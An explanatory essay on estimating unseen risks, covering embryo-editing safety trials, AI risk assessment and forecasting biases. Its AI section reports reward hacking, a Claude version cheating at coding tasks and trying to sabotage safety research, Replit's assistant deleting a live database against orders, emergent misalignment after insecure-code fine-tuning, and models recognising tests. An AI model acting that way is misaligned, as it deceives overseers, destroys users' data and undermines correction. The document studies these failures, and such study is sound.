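The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that "the real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of the child." Suppose that 3% of children have a serious birth defect and that editing raises this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.03(0.97)+0.04(0.96)\,]}{(0.04-0.03)^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

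children in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A larger harm would be easier to find. If editing doubled the rate to 6%, about 750 children per group would be enough.

Few families have a strong medical reason to join a trial of embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have eggs fertilised outside the body (IVF) and choose an embryo without the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would pass a disorder to every embryo. At twelve a year, recruiting 5,300 children would take more than 440 years. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of such couples are at risk of passing on sickle-cell disease. Even so, a trial that recruited quickly would probably have to include families with a safer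 option, and offering them editing would be hard to justify without already knowing that it was safe.

According to Saha, some people see He Jiankui's experiment as evidence of safety because nobody has reported problems in the twins. Even if all three edited children are perfectly healthy, that would only rule out a rate of harm above 63%. (This is the exact limit, because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.)

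A child born in 2030 will turn 70 in 2100, so a trial would have to follow people for longer than most researchers' careers to detect an increase in dementia. The participants would not have agreed to join and could leave at any time. Effects on descendants would take even longer to appear. If an edited person has one changed copy of a gene, each of their children has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If the edit harms only people with two changed copies, the harm might first appear generations later, when two distant descendants have a child together.

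Medicine has already caused this kind of delayed harm. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, doctors in Boston reported that seven of eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer had mothers who had taken it. They noticed the cancer because it almost never occurred in women so young. If the drug had instead caused a small increase in a common cancer of old age, doctors might never have made the connection.

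### What happened with IVF

Supporters of embryo editing often point out that people once feared IVF too. In 1971 the bioethicist Leon Kass argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that IVF was an unethical experiment on the unborn, because doctors could not rule out serious harm to a child who had no say. That year Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work, partly because it wanted more primate studies first. Edwards and Steptoe found private money, and in July 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born through IVF.

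More than ten million other people have since been born through IVF, which accounted for 2.6% of US births in 2023. The great majority are healthy, but follow-up studies did find some risks. In *Reproductive Technologies and the Risk of Birth Defects* (2012), Michael Davies and colleagues compared about 6,200 Australian births after assisted conception with some 300,000 others. Birth defects affected 8.3% of the assisted births and 5.8% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the parents, the researchers found no clear increase with ordinary IVF. They still found an increase when a single sperm had been injected into the egg, though the fathers' infertility may be part of the reason. A more obvious risk came from transferring several embryos at once, which led to twins and triplets who were often born too early. Many clinics now transfer only one embryo.

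Kass was right that nobody could show IVF was safe in 1971, but the severe harms he worried about did not appear. If governments had insisted on proof, doctors would have had no way to collect it, and millions of people would not have been born. This is the best argument against demanding certainty about editing.

But IVF does not deliberately change a child's DNA. Its known risks mostly show up around birth, so doctors could spot them within a few years and treat the next patients differently. The oldest person conceived through IVF is 48, so nobody yet knows how such people fare at 80. People also choose IVF as the comparison knowing that it turned out well. Someone who compared embryo editing to diethylstilbestrol would be much more pessimistic, and it is hard to say which comparison is better.

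### Companies, laws and calls for a pause

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced the first company to say publicly that it would develop gene-edited babies, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). It closed in March 2026, which Tie blamed on a conflict between its founders. Her next company, Origin Genomics, says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that the company was testing its technology on cells and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

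A rival, Preventive, says it aims to find out whether editing can safely correct severe genetic diseases. It has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, promotes giving more people "smart genes". Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in 2025 that someone with enough money could probably get edited embryos implanted abroad within 12 to 24 months.

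In a May 2025 editorial, leaders of three gene- and cell-therapy organisations estimated that understanding the risks of embryo editing would take "much more than a decade". They called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. There is a precedent for such a pause, as biologists stopped some genetic research ahead of the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

The medical case for editing is strongest for couples who have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child. Treating a patient after birth has to reach billions of cells and can cost millions of dollars. Lucas Harrington, Preventive's co-founder, has estimated that editing an embryo might cost a few thousand. A successful edit could also spare the patient's descendants the disease. Michelle Lynn Hall, a biotechnology investor, called it "more humane to cure the disease earlier vs later" in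 an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with the rare couples who have no alternative and expand only if editing proves safe. She also thinks some people in embryo-editing companies are naive about what could go wrong.

Opponents reply that so few couples need editing that companies will have to look for other customers. Berry agrees about the numbers but welcomes the result, and told the same meeting that germline modification is "only for enhancement". Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use it reluctantly. A parent who has suffered racial discrimination, for example, might feel obliged to change a child's skin colour. Such pressure could harm a society even if every edit worked as planned, and no embryo test could detect the harm.

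Polls have not settled what the public wants. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of them called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

The US ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo depends on a short passage in spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would do so. Congress has added the passage each year for about a decade, and the ban would lapse if Congress left it out. Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports. South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists,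 ethicists and patient advocates objected, and a national consultation on the issue began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

In the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson call for enforceable international standards because a company can move to a country with looser rules. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes their argument.

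*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports an argument by two other bioethicists, Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan, that new molecular methods could make inherited edits reversible. This would weaken one of the main objections to such edits. If the methods worked, descendants might not have to live with an ancestor's mistake. But doctors would first have to discover the harm, and for a disease of old age that could take 70 years. Reversing the edit in an embryo would also not help people who already had the disease.

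## Advanced AI: inferring future behaviour from present systems

Geneticists can learn something about a gene edit from people who carry the same variant naturally. For advanced AI, the nearest equivalent is the AI that people already use. Much of it runs on language models, programs that companies train first to predict text and then to act as assistants. Researchers can test a language model much more freely than an embryo, because they can run thousands of copies and change one thing at a time. But they are most worried about future models, so they have to judge which results will still hold for those.

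### Ability, tendency and surroundings

An AI system can cause a disaster only if it is able to, if it acts in the harmful way, and if nothing stops it in time. The chance of disaster is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{able and acts})$$

Researchers need different evidence for what a system can do, how it tends to behave and what its surroundings permit. They test its abilities by giving it hard tasks and helping it to succeed. They study its tendencies by watching what it does when it has more than one option. They assess its surroundings by checking which computers it can reach, who reviews its work and how well a potential target is defended.

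A low value for any one factor makes the product low, so a system that can't carry out an attack is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies. Knowing that one factor is high is much less informative, since most chemists, for example, could poison someone but hardly any do.

The factors also affect each other. A more capable system is more likely to recognise a test, which makes its behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Once a system has proved useful, people also tend to give it more access and check its work less. A gain in ability can therefore raise all three factors, and an analyst who updates only the estimate of ability will underestimate the risk.

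Engineers can often work out how a machine will behave from its design. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain why this doesn't work for language models. Developers don't write a model's internal rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output fits the data, and developers then have to experiment to find out how the model behaves. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model in a laboratory can give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere.

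### What researchers predicted in 2016

Some early predictions about AI accidents are now old enough to check. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five kinds of accident that they expected to matter more as AI improved. They reasoned from problems with the machine learning of the time and avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

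| Problem | What the robot might do | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | Coding assistants have deleted data that users wanted to keep |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Models have learned to cheat at coding tasks |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every item | Developers still train and judge models by cheap substitutes for what they want |
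| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Rare in language models, though cars under test have killed people |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Driver-assistance software has missed unusual obstacles |

Amodei and colleagues' clearest success was their prediction about reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and reward hacking means earning it without doing the job. They expected this to become more common as AI systems and their tasks became more complex. Anthropic later trained a version of its language model Claude on coding tasks, some of which had loopholes. The model learned to use the loopholes, as the AI researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. But reward hacking was already known in 2016, so Amodei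 and colleagues were extending a known failure to more capable systems, which is easier than predicting a new one. They cited an experiment in which a computer was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time, and instead evolved a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC.

One part of the side-effects problem has turned out to be easier than researchers feared. They worried that designers could never list everything a robot should avoid damaging, but language models have learned much of that list from ordinary text. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) already judged it realistic for AI to use common sense to avoid such damage. However, a system can know what to avoid and still do the damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes.

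The dangers of exploration have mostly not appeared in language models, which do their trial and error inside computers, where developers can usually undo a mistake. But an automated car's mistakes can be fatal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In May 2016, a month before Amodei and colleagues published their list, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the Tesla's driver died.

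The software failed in both cases, but the companies expected failures and relied on a person to take over. Uber's operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case they blamed the driver's overreliance on the automation and a monitoring system that did not keep drivers engaged. None of the five headings covers managers who fail to check on operators. Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer centre in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson. The developers couldn't use patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted the result enough to use it on patients.

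Three chosen cases show that the list was incomplete, though not how often accidents have organisational causes. Amodei and colleagues knew the list was incomplete and named privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics they would not cover. Abuse, meaning deliberate misuse, is now one of the main subjects of AI risk assessment.

The list is hard to grade more exactly because Amodei and colleagues gave no rates or dates, and headings as broad as "side effects" fit many different failures. Hausfather and colleagues could score old climate projections because those projections gave numbers.

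### An experiment that researchers failed to predict

In February 2025, researchers reported a failure that Amodei and colleagues had not described. The fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

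As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis, and in other answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

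On eight questions the researchers selected, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a longer list they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to an interview with Evans, the paper's senior author, on the podcast AXRP (2025). The 6% is the fairer measure of how often the behaviour occurs, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for their striking answers.

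The team trained other models to find out what had caused the change:

- Nearly identical examples with secure code produced almost no misalignment, so training on code was not the cause.
- Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class, did not produce it either. The code was the same, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests produced a different result. That model helped with dangerous requests but rarely gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did the opposite and still refused most harmful requests.

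A developer who checked only whether the insecure-code model refused dangerous requests would have missed most of the problem. A test of general knowledge would not have revealed it either, since the model's score fell only slightly. The model's tendencies had changed a great deal with little change in its abilities outside coding.

Before releasing the result, the researchers also asked other AI researchers, including safety researchers, to predict what such an experiment would find, without revealing that the result was surprising. The respondents did not expect it. Evans described this to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey", so it is weak evidence about the whole field, but better than asking people afterwards, when they may wrongly believe they had expected the result. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

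Evans's own team found the effect by accident. They were studying whether models could describe their own habits, and noticed that the model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned. Jan Betley then tested the model on unrelated questions. Evans at first suspected that the training had simply broken it. He told the AXRP podcast that the effect would not have been hard to discover earlier, and that it might already exist in the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

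Evans has a tentative explanation. A language model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and the helpful assistant is one of them. The insecure code is evidence about which character the model should now imitate. Let $D$ be the 6,000 examples, $B$ a broadly malicious character and $N$ a narrow one that is malicious only when writing code. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(D \mid N)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(N)}$$

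Both characters would write the insecure code, so the first ratio on the right is about 1 and the examples barely favour one character over the other. The result therefore depends on which character was more probable beforehand, just as the two assessors' results depended on the different beta distributions they started from. Ordinary text contains many villains, but very few people who are kind and honest except when they write Python. Training doesn't actually carry out this calculation, and Evans says that nobody has a full explanation. Neural networks can also learn very narrow habits, so the broad character was not inevitable.

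The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% of answers in GPT-4.1, a more capable successor to GPT-4o. A developer who had tested only a weaker model would have been wrongly reassured about the stronger one. One possible reason for the difference is that weaker models don't understand why it is wrong to give a beginner flawed code without a warning, in which case a better understanding of human values made the failure worse.

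### How well the result has held up

Other groups have since repeated the experiment many times, with mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 models that anyone can download on insecure code. They trained each model twice and scored its answers to 240 prompts. Only two became misaligned both times. These were the larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs.

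Training on harmful advice seems to produce emergent misalignment more reliably than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases after narrow training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by changing the pretraining text. Some of the four models behaved much better before the narrow training, but all four became misaligned after it.

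The percentages are less reliable than they look, because another AI model usually scores the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or cut-off on the same answers changes the rate substantially. It also describes the cause as still contested.

Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, they found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet measurably misaligned. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful after watching a smaller model during training. The two groups may differ partly because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if they found no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code. Even when stopped early, one of their two large models behaved like the fully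 trained version when they used hostile prompts. A developer would also only know when to stop if they were already testing for this failure, so stopping early doesn't help with the next unexpected one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could use a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This might let developers spot a vulnerable model in advance, but researchers knew what to predict only because someone had already found the effect.

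Betley and colleagues used an artificial set of examples that few companies would choose, but Anthropic's experiment with loopholes was closer to the way companies train models. According to Evans, the version of Claude that learned to cheat also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding, and tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it on a real codebase. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was the lead author of the 2016 list. He and his colleagues had predicted the cheating but not that it would spread to unrelated behaviour, much as Molina and Rowland identified the right chemicals but not the reactions that caused the ozone hole.

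### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including dangerous tasks. Testers start with a harm, such as a cyberattack, and work out the steps needed to cause it. They turn some of those steps into exercises with checkable results, such as breaking into a practice network. Then they give the model suitable tools, run it many times and record how often it succeeds. Some studies also compare people working with and without the model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 exercise by the research institute RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference, though the result applies only to the models of that time.

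Success in a test exercise shows that the model has the ability, but failure doesn't show that it lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or clearer instructions. A low success rate can also be misleading if the model can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). Whether an attacker gets 100 attempts depends on the target's defences, which the exercise usually leaves out.

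*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 22 experts who met to discuss how to turn such results into estimates of risk. The experts thought standard tests were useful mainly as signs that an ability exists. They worried that models reach the top score on many tests, that companies may train for the test or leave out bad results, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. Touzet and colleagues make the more basic point that an ability is a source of risk, not a risk itself. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a test score is at most one input to the table.

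### From test scores to an estimate of risk

A risk model tries to supply the rest of the table. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Malcolm Murray and others proposed in 2025. In outline, the analysts

1. choose scenarios that combine a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack;
2. divide each scenario into steps, and note how often someone tries, how likely they are to get through each step, and how much damage follows;
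3. use past incidents to estimate those numbers for attackers without AI;
4. pick test results that bear on them, such as a model's score on hacking exercises;
5. ask experts how much a model with that score would change each number, and how unsure they are;
6. repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a spread of possible damage.

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, each attempt has four steps, each step works half the time, and a successful attack costs $1 million. The expected damage is

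$$100 \times 0.5^4 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$6.25\text{ million a year}$$

If an AI system raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the damage roughly doubles, to $13 million. If it also makes attacks easy enough that criminals try twice as often, the damage doubles again. Small improvements on several tests can therefore add up to a large change in risk that nobody would notice from one score.

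The result depends heavily on how the steps are related. Suppose the experts don't know whether AI will raise each step's chance to 80% or lower it to 40%, perhaps because defenders will use AI too, and they think both equally likely. The average is still 60%. If the four steps vary independently, the expected damage is still $13 million. If one underlying ability makes all four high or all four low, it is

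$$100 \times \frac{0.8^4 + 0.4^4}{2} \times \$1\text{ million} \approx \$22\text{ million}$$

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their uncertain numbers are independent, though a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. This is the same mistake as treating a reactor's pumps as independent, and it is just as hard to correct, because a model with ten uncertain numbers has 45 pairs to check for dependence.

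The data are also poor. Records of cyberattacks rarely note whether the attacker used AI, and as more attackers use it, analysts lose the comparison group they need for step 3. Few experts understand both AI and the field of attack, so some analysts have asked language models to answer in their place. The models' answers can resemble human estimates, but Jackson and colleagues worry about using AI systems to judge the risks of AI systems, especially when the answers can't be checked against facts.

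Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because no such catastrophe has happened. Waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking which assumptions change the answer most, and building several models to see whether they agree. Agreement would be reassuring only if the models used different sources of information. The two analyses of CCR5, for example, agreed because both used the same faulty genetic readings.

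Even so, rough models can help compare safeguards, because two models that disagree about the total damage may still agree on which safeguard prevents more of it. Rough models are much less useful for showing that a system is safe, because they include only the scenarios analysts chose. Jackson and colleagues say many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. Several of them helped develop the methods they review, which makes the admission more convincing.

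### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Carpenter and his colleagues concentrate on the scenarios that are missing. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. If each group causes disasters at its own average rate, the total rate is

$$\phi = \phi_{\text{observed}} + \phi_{\text{imagined}} + \phi_{\text{unimagined}}$$

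An analyst who works only from history estimates the first term and treats the others as zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this habit the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. They propose moving as many outcomes as possible out of the last group. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI disasters, including what could have prevented them. A team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Officials would combine the estimates, and the teams would then start again. The two teams would be independent, presumably so that nobody judges the likelihood of their own story.

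They point to a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a radioactive car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta, although nothing like it had ever happened. This supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers were told to assume the attack and did not have to estimate how likely it was, which is the harder question for AI.

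The process also can't show how much remains in the last group. Even expert mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated what was missing. A team that has written 200 disaster stories may feel that it has covered everything. In early 2025, those stories probably wouldn't have included a model that learned to write bad code and then praised Nazis. Still, writing the stories takes far fewer resources than building AI systems, and a listed scenario at least gives testers something to look for.

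### Why limited ability is a temporary reason for safety

A developer may judge its current models safe because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That can be a good reason, but it weakens as the models improve.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a disaster, a 1 in 10 chance of acting on that ability if it has it, and a 1 in 2 chance of not being stopped if it acts. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 1 in 20,000. If a later model has an even chance of being able to cause a disaster and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 40. The earlier estimate was correct, but almost all of the safety came from the model's probable lack of ability, which the developer was working to change. Testers know least about the other two factors because they had no need to estimate them precisely while the first was tiny.

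The faster the models improve, the sooner a reassuring gap in their abilities closes. If progress doubles in speed, a gap that would have lasted two years lasts one. The experts convened by Jackson and colleagues worried that evaluators and risk modellers have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

### Whether safety work has to wait for a design

Some well-known AI researchers have argued that it makes little sense to work on the safety of a machine before anyone knows how to build it. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before working out how to control systems much smarter than people. He compared the demand for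 urgency to a demand in 1925 for rules on airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

The history of aviation gives LeCun some support. In Downer's account, airliners became reliable because manufacturers refined one basic design for decades and investigated every crash. Nobody could have done that work in 1925. But this method depends on learning from crashes, and is acceptable only when each crash is small enough for society to absorb.

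Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to such arguments in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. Companies are spending heavily to build very capable AI, so asking what happens if they succeed is part of planning for it. He also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. This example is unusually favourable to Russell's case, since many predicted breakthroughs have taken decades or never come. But it does show that an expert's confidence can't reliably rule out a sudden discovery.

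"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a fair test of this dispute because it was written in 2016, years before today's assistants existed. Developers of language models have hardly used some of its ideas, such as penalising a robot for changing its environment. But its section on scalable oversight also suggested training a program to predict people's judgements from a limited number of examples, then using the predictions as the reward. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, helped to show in 2017 that this worked, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. Early work was more useful where it dealt with a general problem, in this case that people can't check everything, than where it depended on a particular kind of machine.

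Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a more moderate version of the sceptics' case in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He supported work on AI safety but thought that the best-known arguments for it relied too much on toy thought experiments. One such argument is that most possible goals would lead a powerful AI system to do harm, so the system that people build will probably do harm. Garfinkel replied that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, since there is only one way for all the windows to be shut. Nobody builds planes like that, because the outcome depends on how designers choose among the possibilities.

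He also expected AI to improve gradually, in which case minor failures should appear before serious ones and give people time to respond. Emergent misalignment, in which training selected a worse character than anyone intended, partly supports this view. Researchers found it in models that could do little damage, and published it so that others could study it. But they found it by luck, in a kind of model that had been available for some time, so even when progress is gradual, noticing a problem still depends on someone running the right test.

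Garfinkel thought that gradual progress would also give institutions time to prepare, though he cited climate change as a danger that people saw coming and still did not handle well enough. Some preparations are useful however future systems are designed. For example, a hospital that can run without its computers is better protected whether a criminal, an AI system or a power cut shuts them down.

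Extra time helps less when a system does its damage before most organisations have started using it. The first users of a new model are usually the people who built it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure their dangerous abilities, and had used these models internally. The company later found that they were somewhat misaligned, which it had not intended. Its staff had been using them to develop the next generation without knowing this.

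## How people judge, forecast and argue about dangers nobody has seen

Anthropic's staff used those models without noticing anything wrong. People who learn about a technology by using it tend to trust it too much, because they may not yet have experienced its rarest failures. People who learn about a danger from stories can make the opposite mistake and find a disaster more believable the more detail the story contains.

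### Rare events and detailed stories

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues asked a hundred students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click showed one random outcome. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for money.

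In one problem, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, since 10% of 32 is 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked to sample the outcomes instead.

The clickers had mostly seen too few outcomes. They typically clicked about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. The chance of seeing no loss in seven clicks is $0.9^7$, or about 48%, so nearly half of them would have had no sign that they could lose 32 points with the button. In later experiments, the gap shrank when people saw more outcomes.

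Nobody has experience of an unbuilt technology, so people have to rely on descriptions of it. At a 1982 conference in Istanbul, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how professional forecasters respond to a description. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%.

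An invasion and a break in diplomatic relations can't be more likely together than a break in relations alone, because every case of both is also a case of the break. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging the combination more likely the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the story easier to imagine. They also found that, in a question about heart attacks, far fewer students made the mistake when they had to say how many people out of 100 fitted each description, instead of giving a percentage.

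Warnings about new technology often take the form of a story with several steps. Suppose that

1. a company builds an AI system that can break into well-defended computers;
2. criminals steal a copy;
3. they use it to get into a power company's network;
4. the company fails to stop them in time;
5. the resulting blackout lasts more than a week.

If a reader thinks each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

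$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Each of the five steps seems likely, but the whole story has only about a one in three chance of happening. Small errors in the estimates also change this result a lot. If each step is really 90% likely, the chance is 59%, and if each is 70% likely, it is 17%.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 2%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

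A long blackout could happen in many ways, so it can be much more likely than any one story about it. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. The mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated what was missing from it, and someone who has just found flaws in one story may likewise underestimate the other routes.

### Confident predictions that failed

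Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Rutherford dismissed atomic power. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a later dismissal by an expert. Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior US officers of the Second World War, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, adding "I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. But his experience was with chemical explosives, which release energy in a completely different way, so it was a poor guide to nuclear weapons.

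People have also confidently predicted changes that did not happen. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Three years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did in 1968.

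Nielsen, a physicist who worried about overpopulation as a child, attributes the change to birth control, the growth of cities, and better ways of producing and distributing food. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes a kind of hubris in pessimism, in which people who don't know of a solution conclude that there isn't one. When Ehrlich's book came out, farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting high-yield wheat, which was part of the solution.

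In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that five metals would be cheaper ten years later, after inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid. Ehrlich would have won in about six in ten of all the ten-year periods from 1900, according to *Luck or Skill?* (2010), by Katherine Kiel and two other economists, yet people still cite the bet as proof that pessimists about resources are wrong.

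Examples like these show that experts can be badly wrong in either direction, but not how often, because people choose examples that are memorable. Hardly anyone remembers the engineers who correctly said that some proposed machine would not work. To measure accuracy, people have to write down many forecasts in advance, and someone has to score all of them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

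The largest attempt to do this for threats to humanity ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, the participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had already made unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events less than two years away. They answered questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used forecasts from experts and superforecasters to weigh the benefits of faster research against its dangers. According to the paper, participants first made their own forecasts, and then experts and superforecasters joined separate online groups. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the merged groups argued with each other and forecast again. Participants could earn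 money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

The typical (median) forecasts for 2100 were far apart, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
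| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

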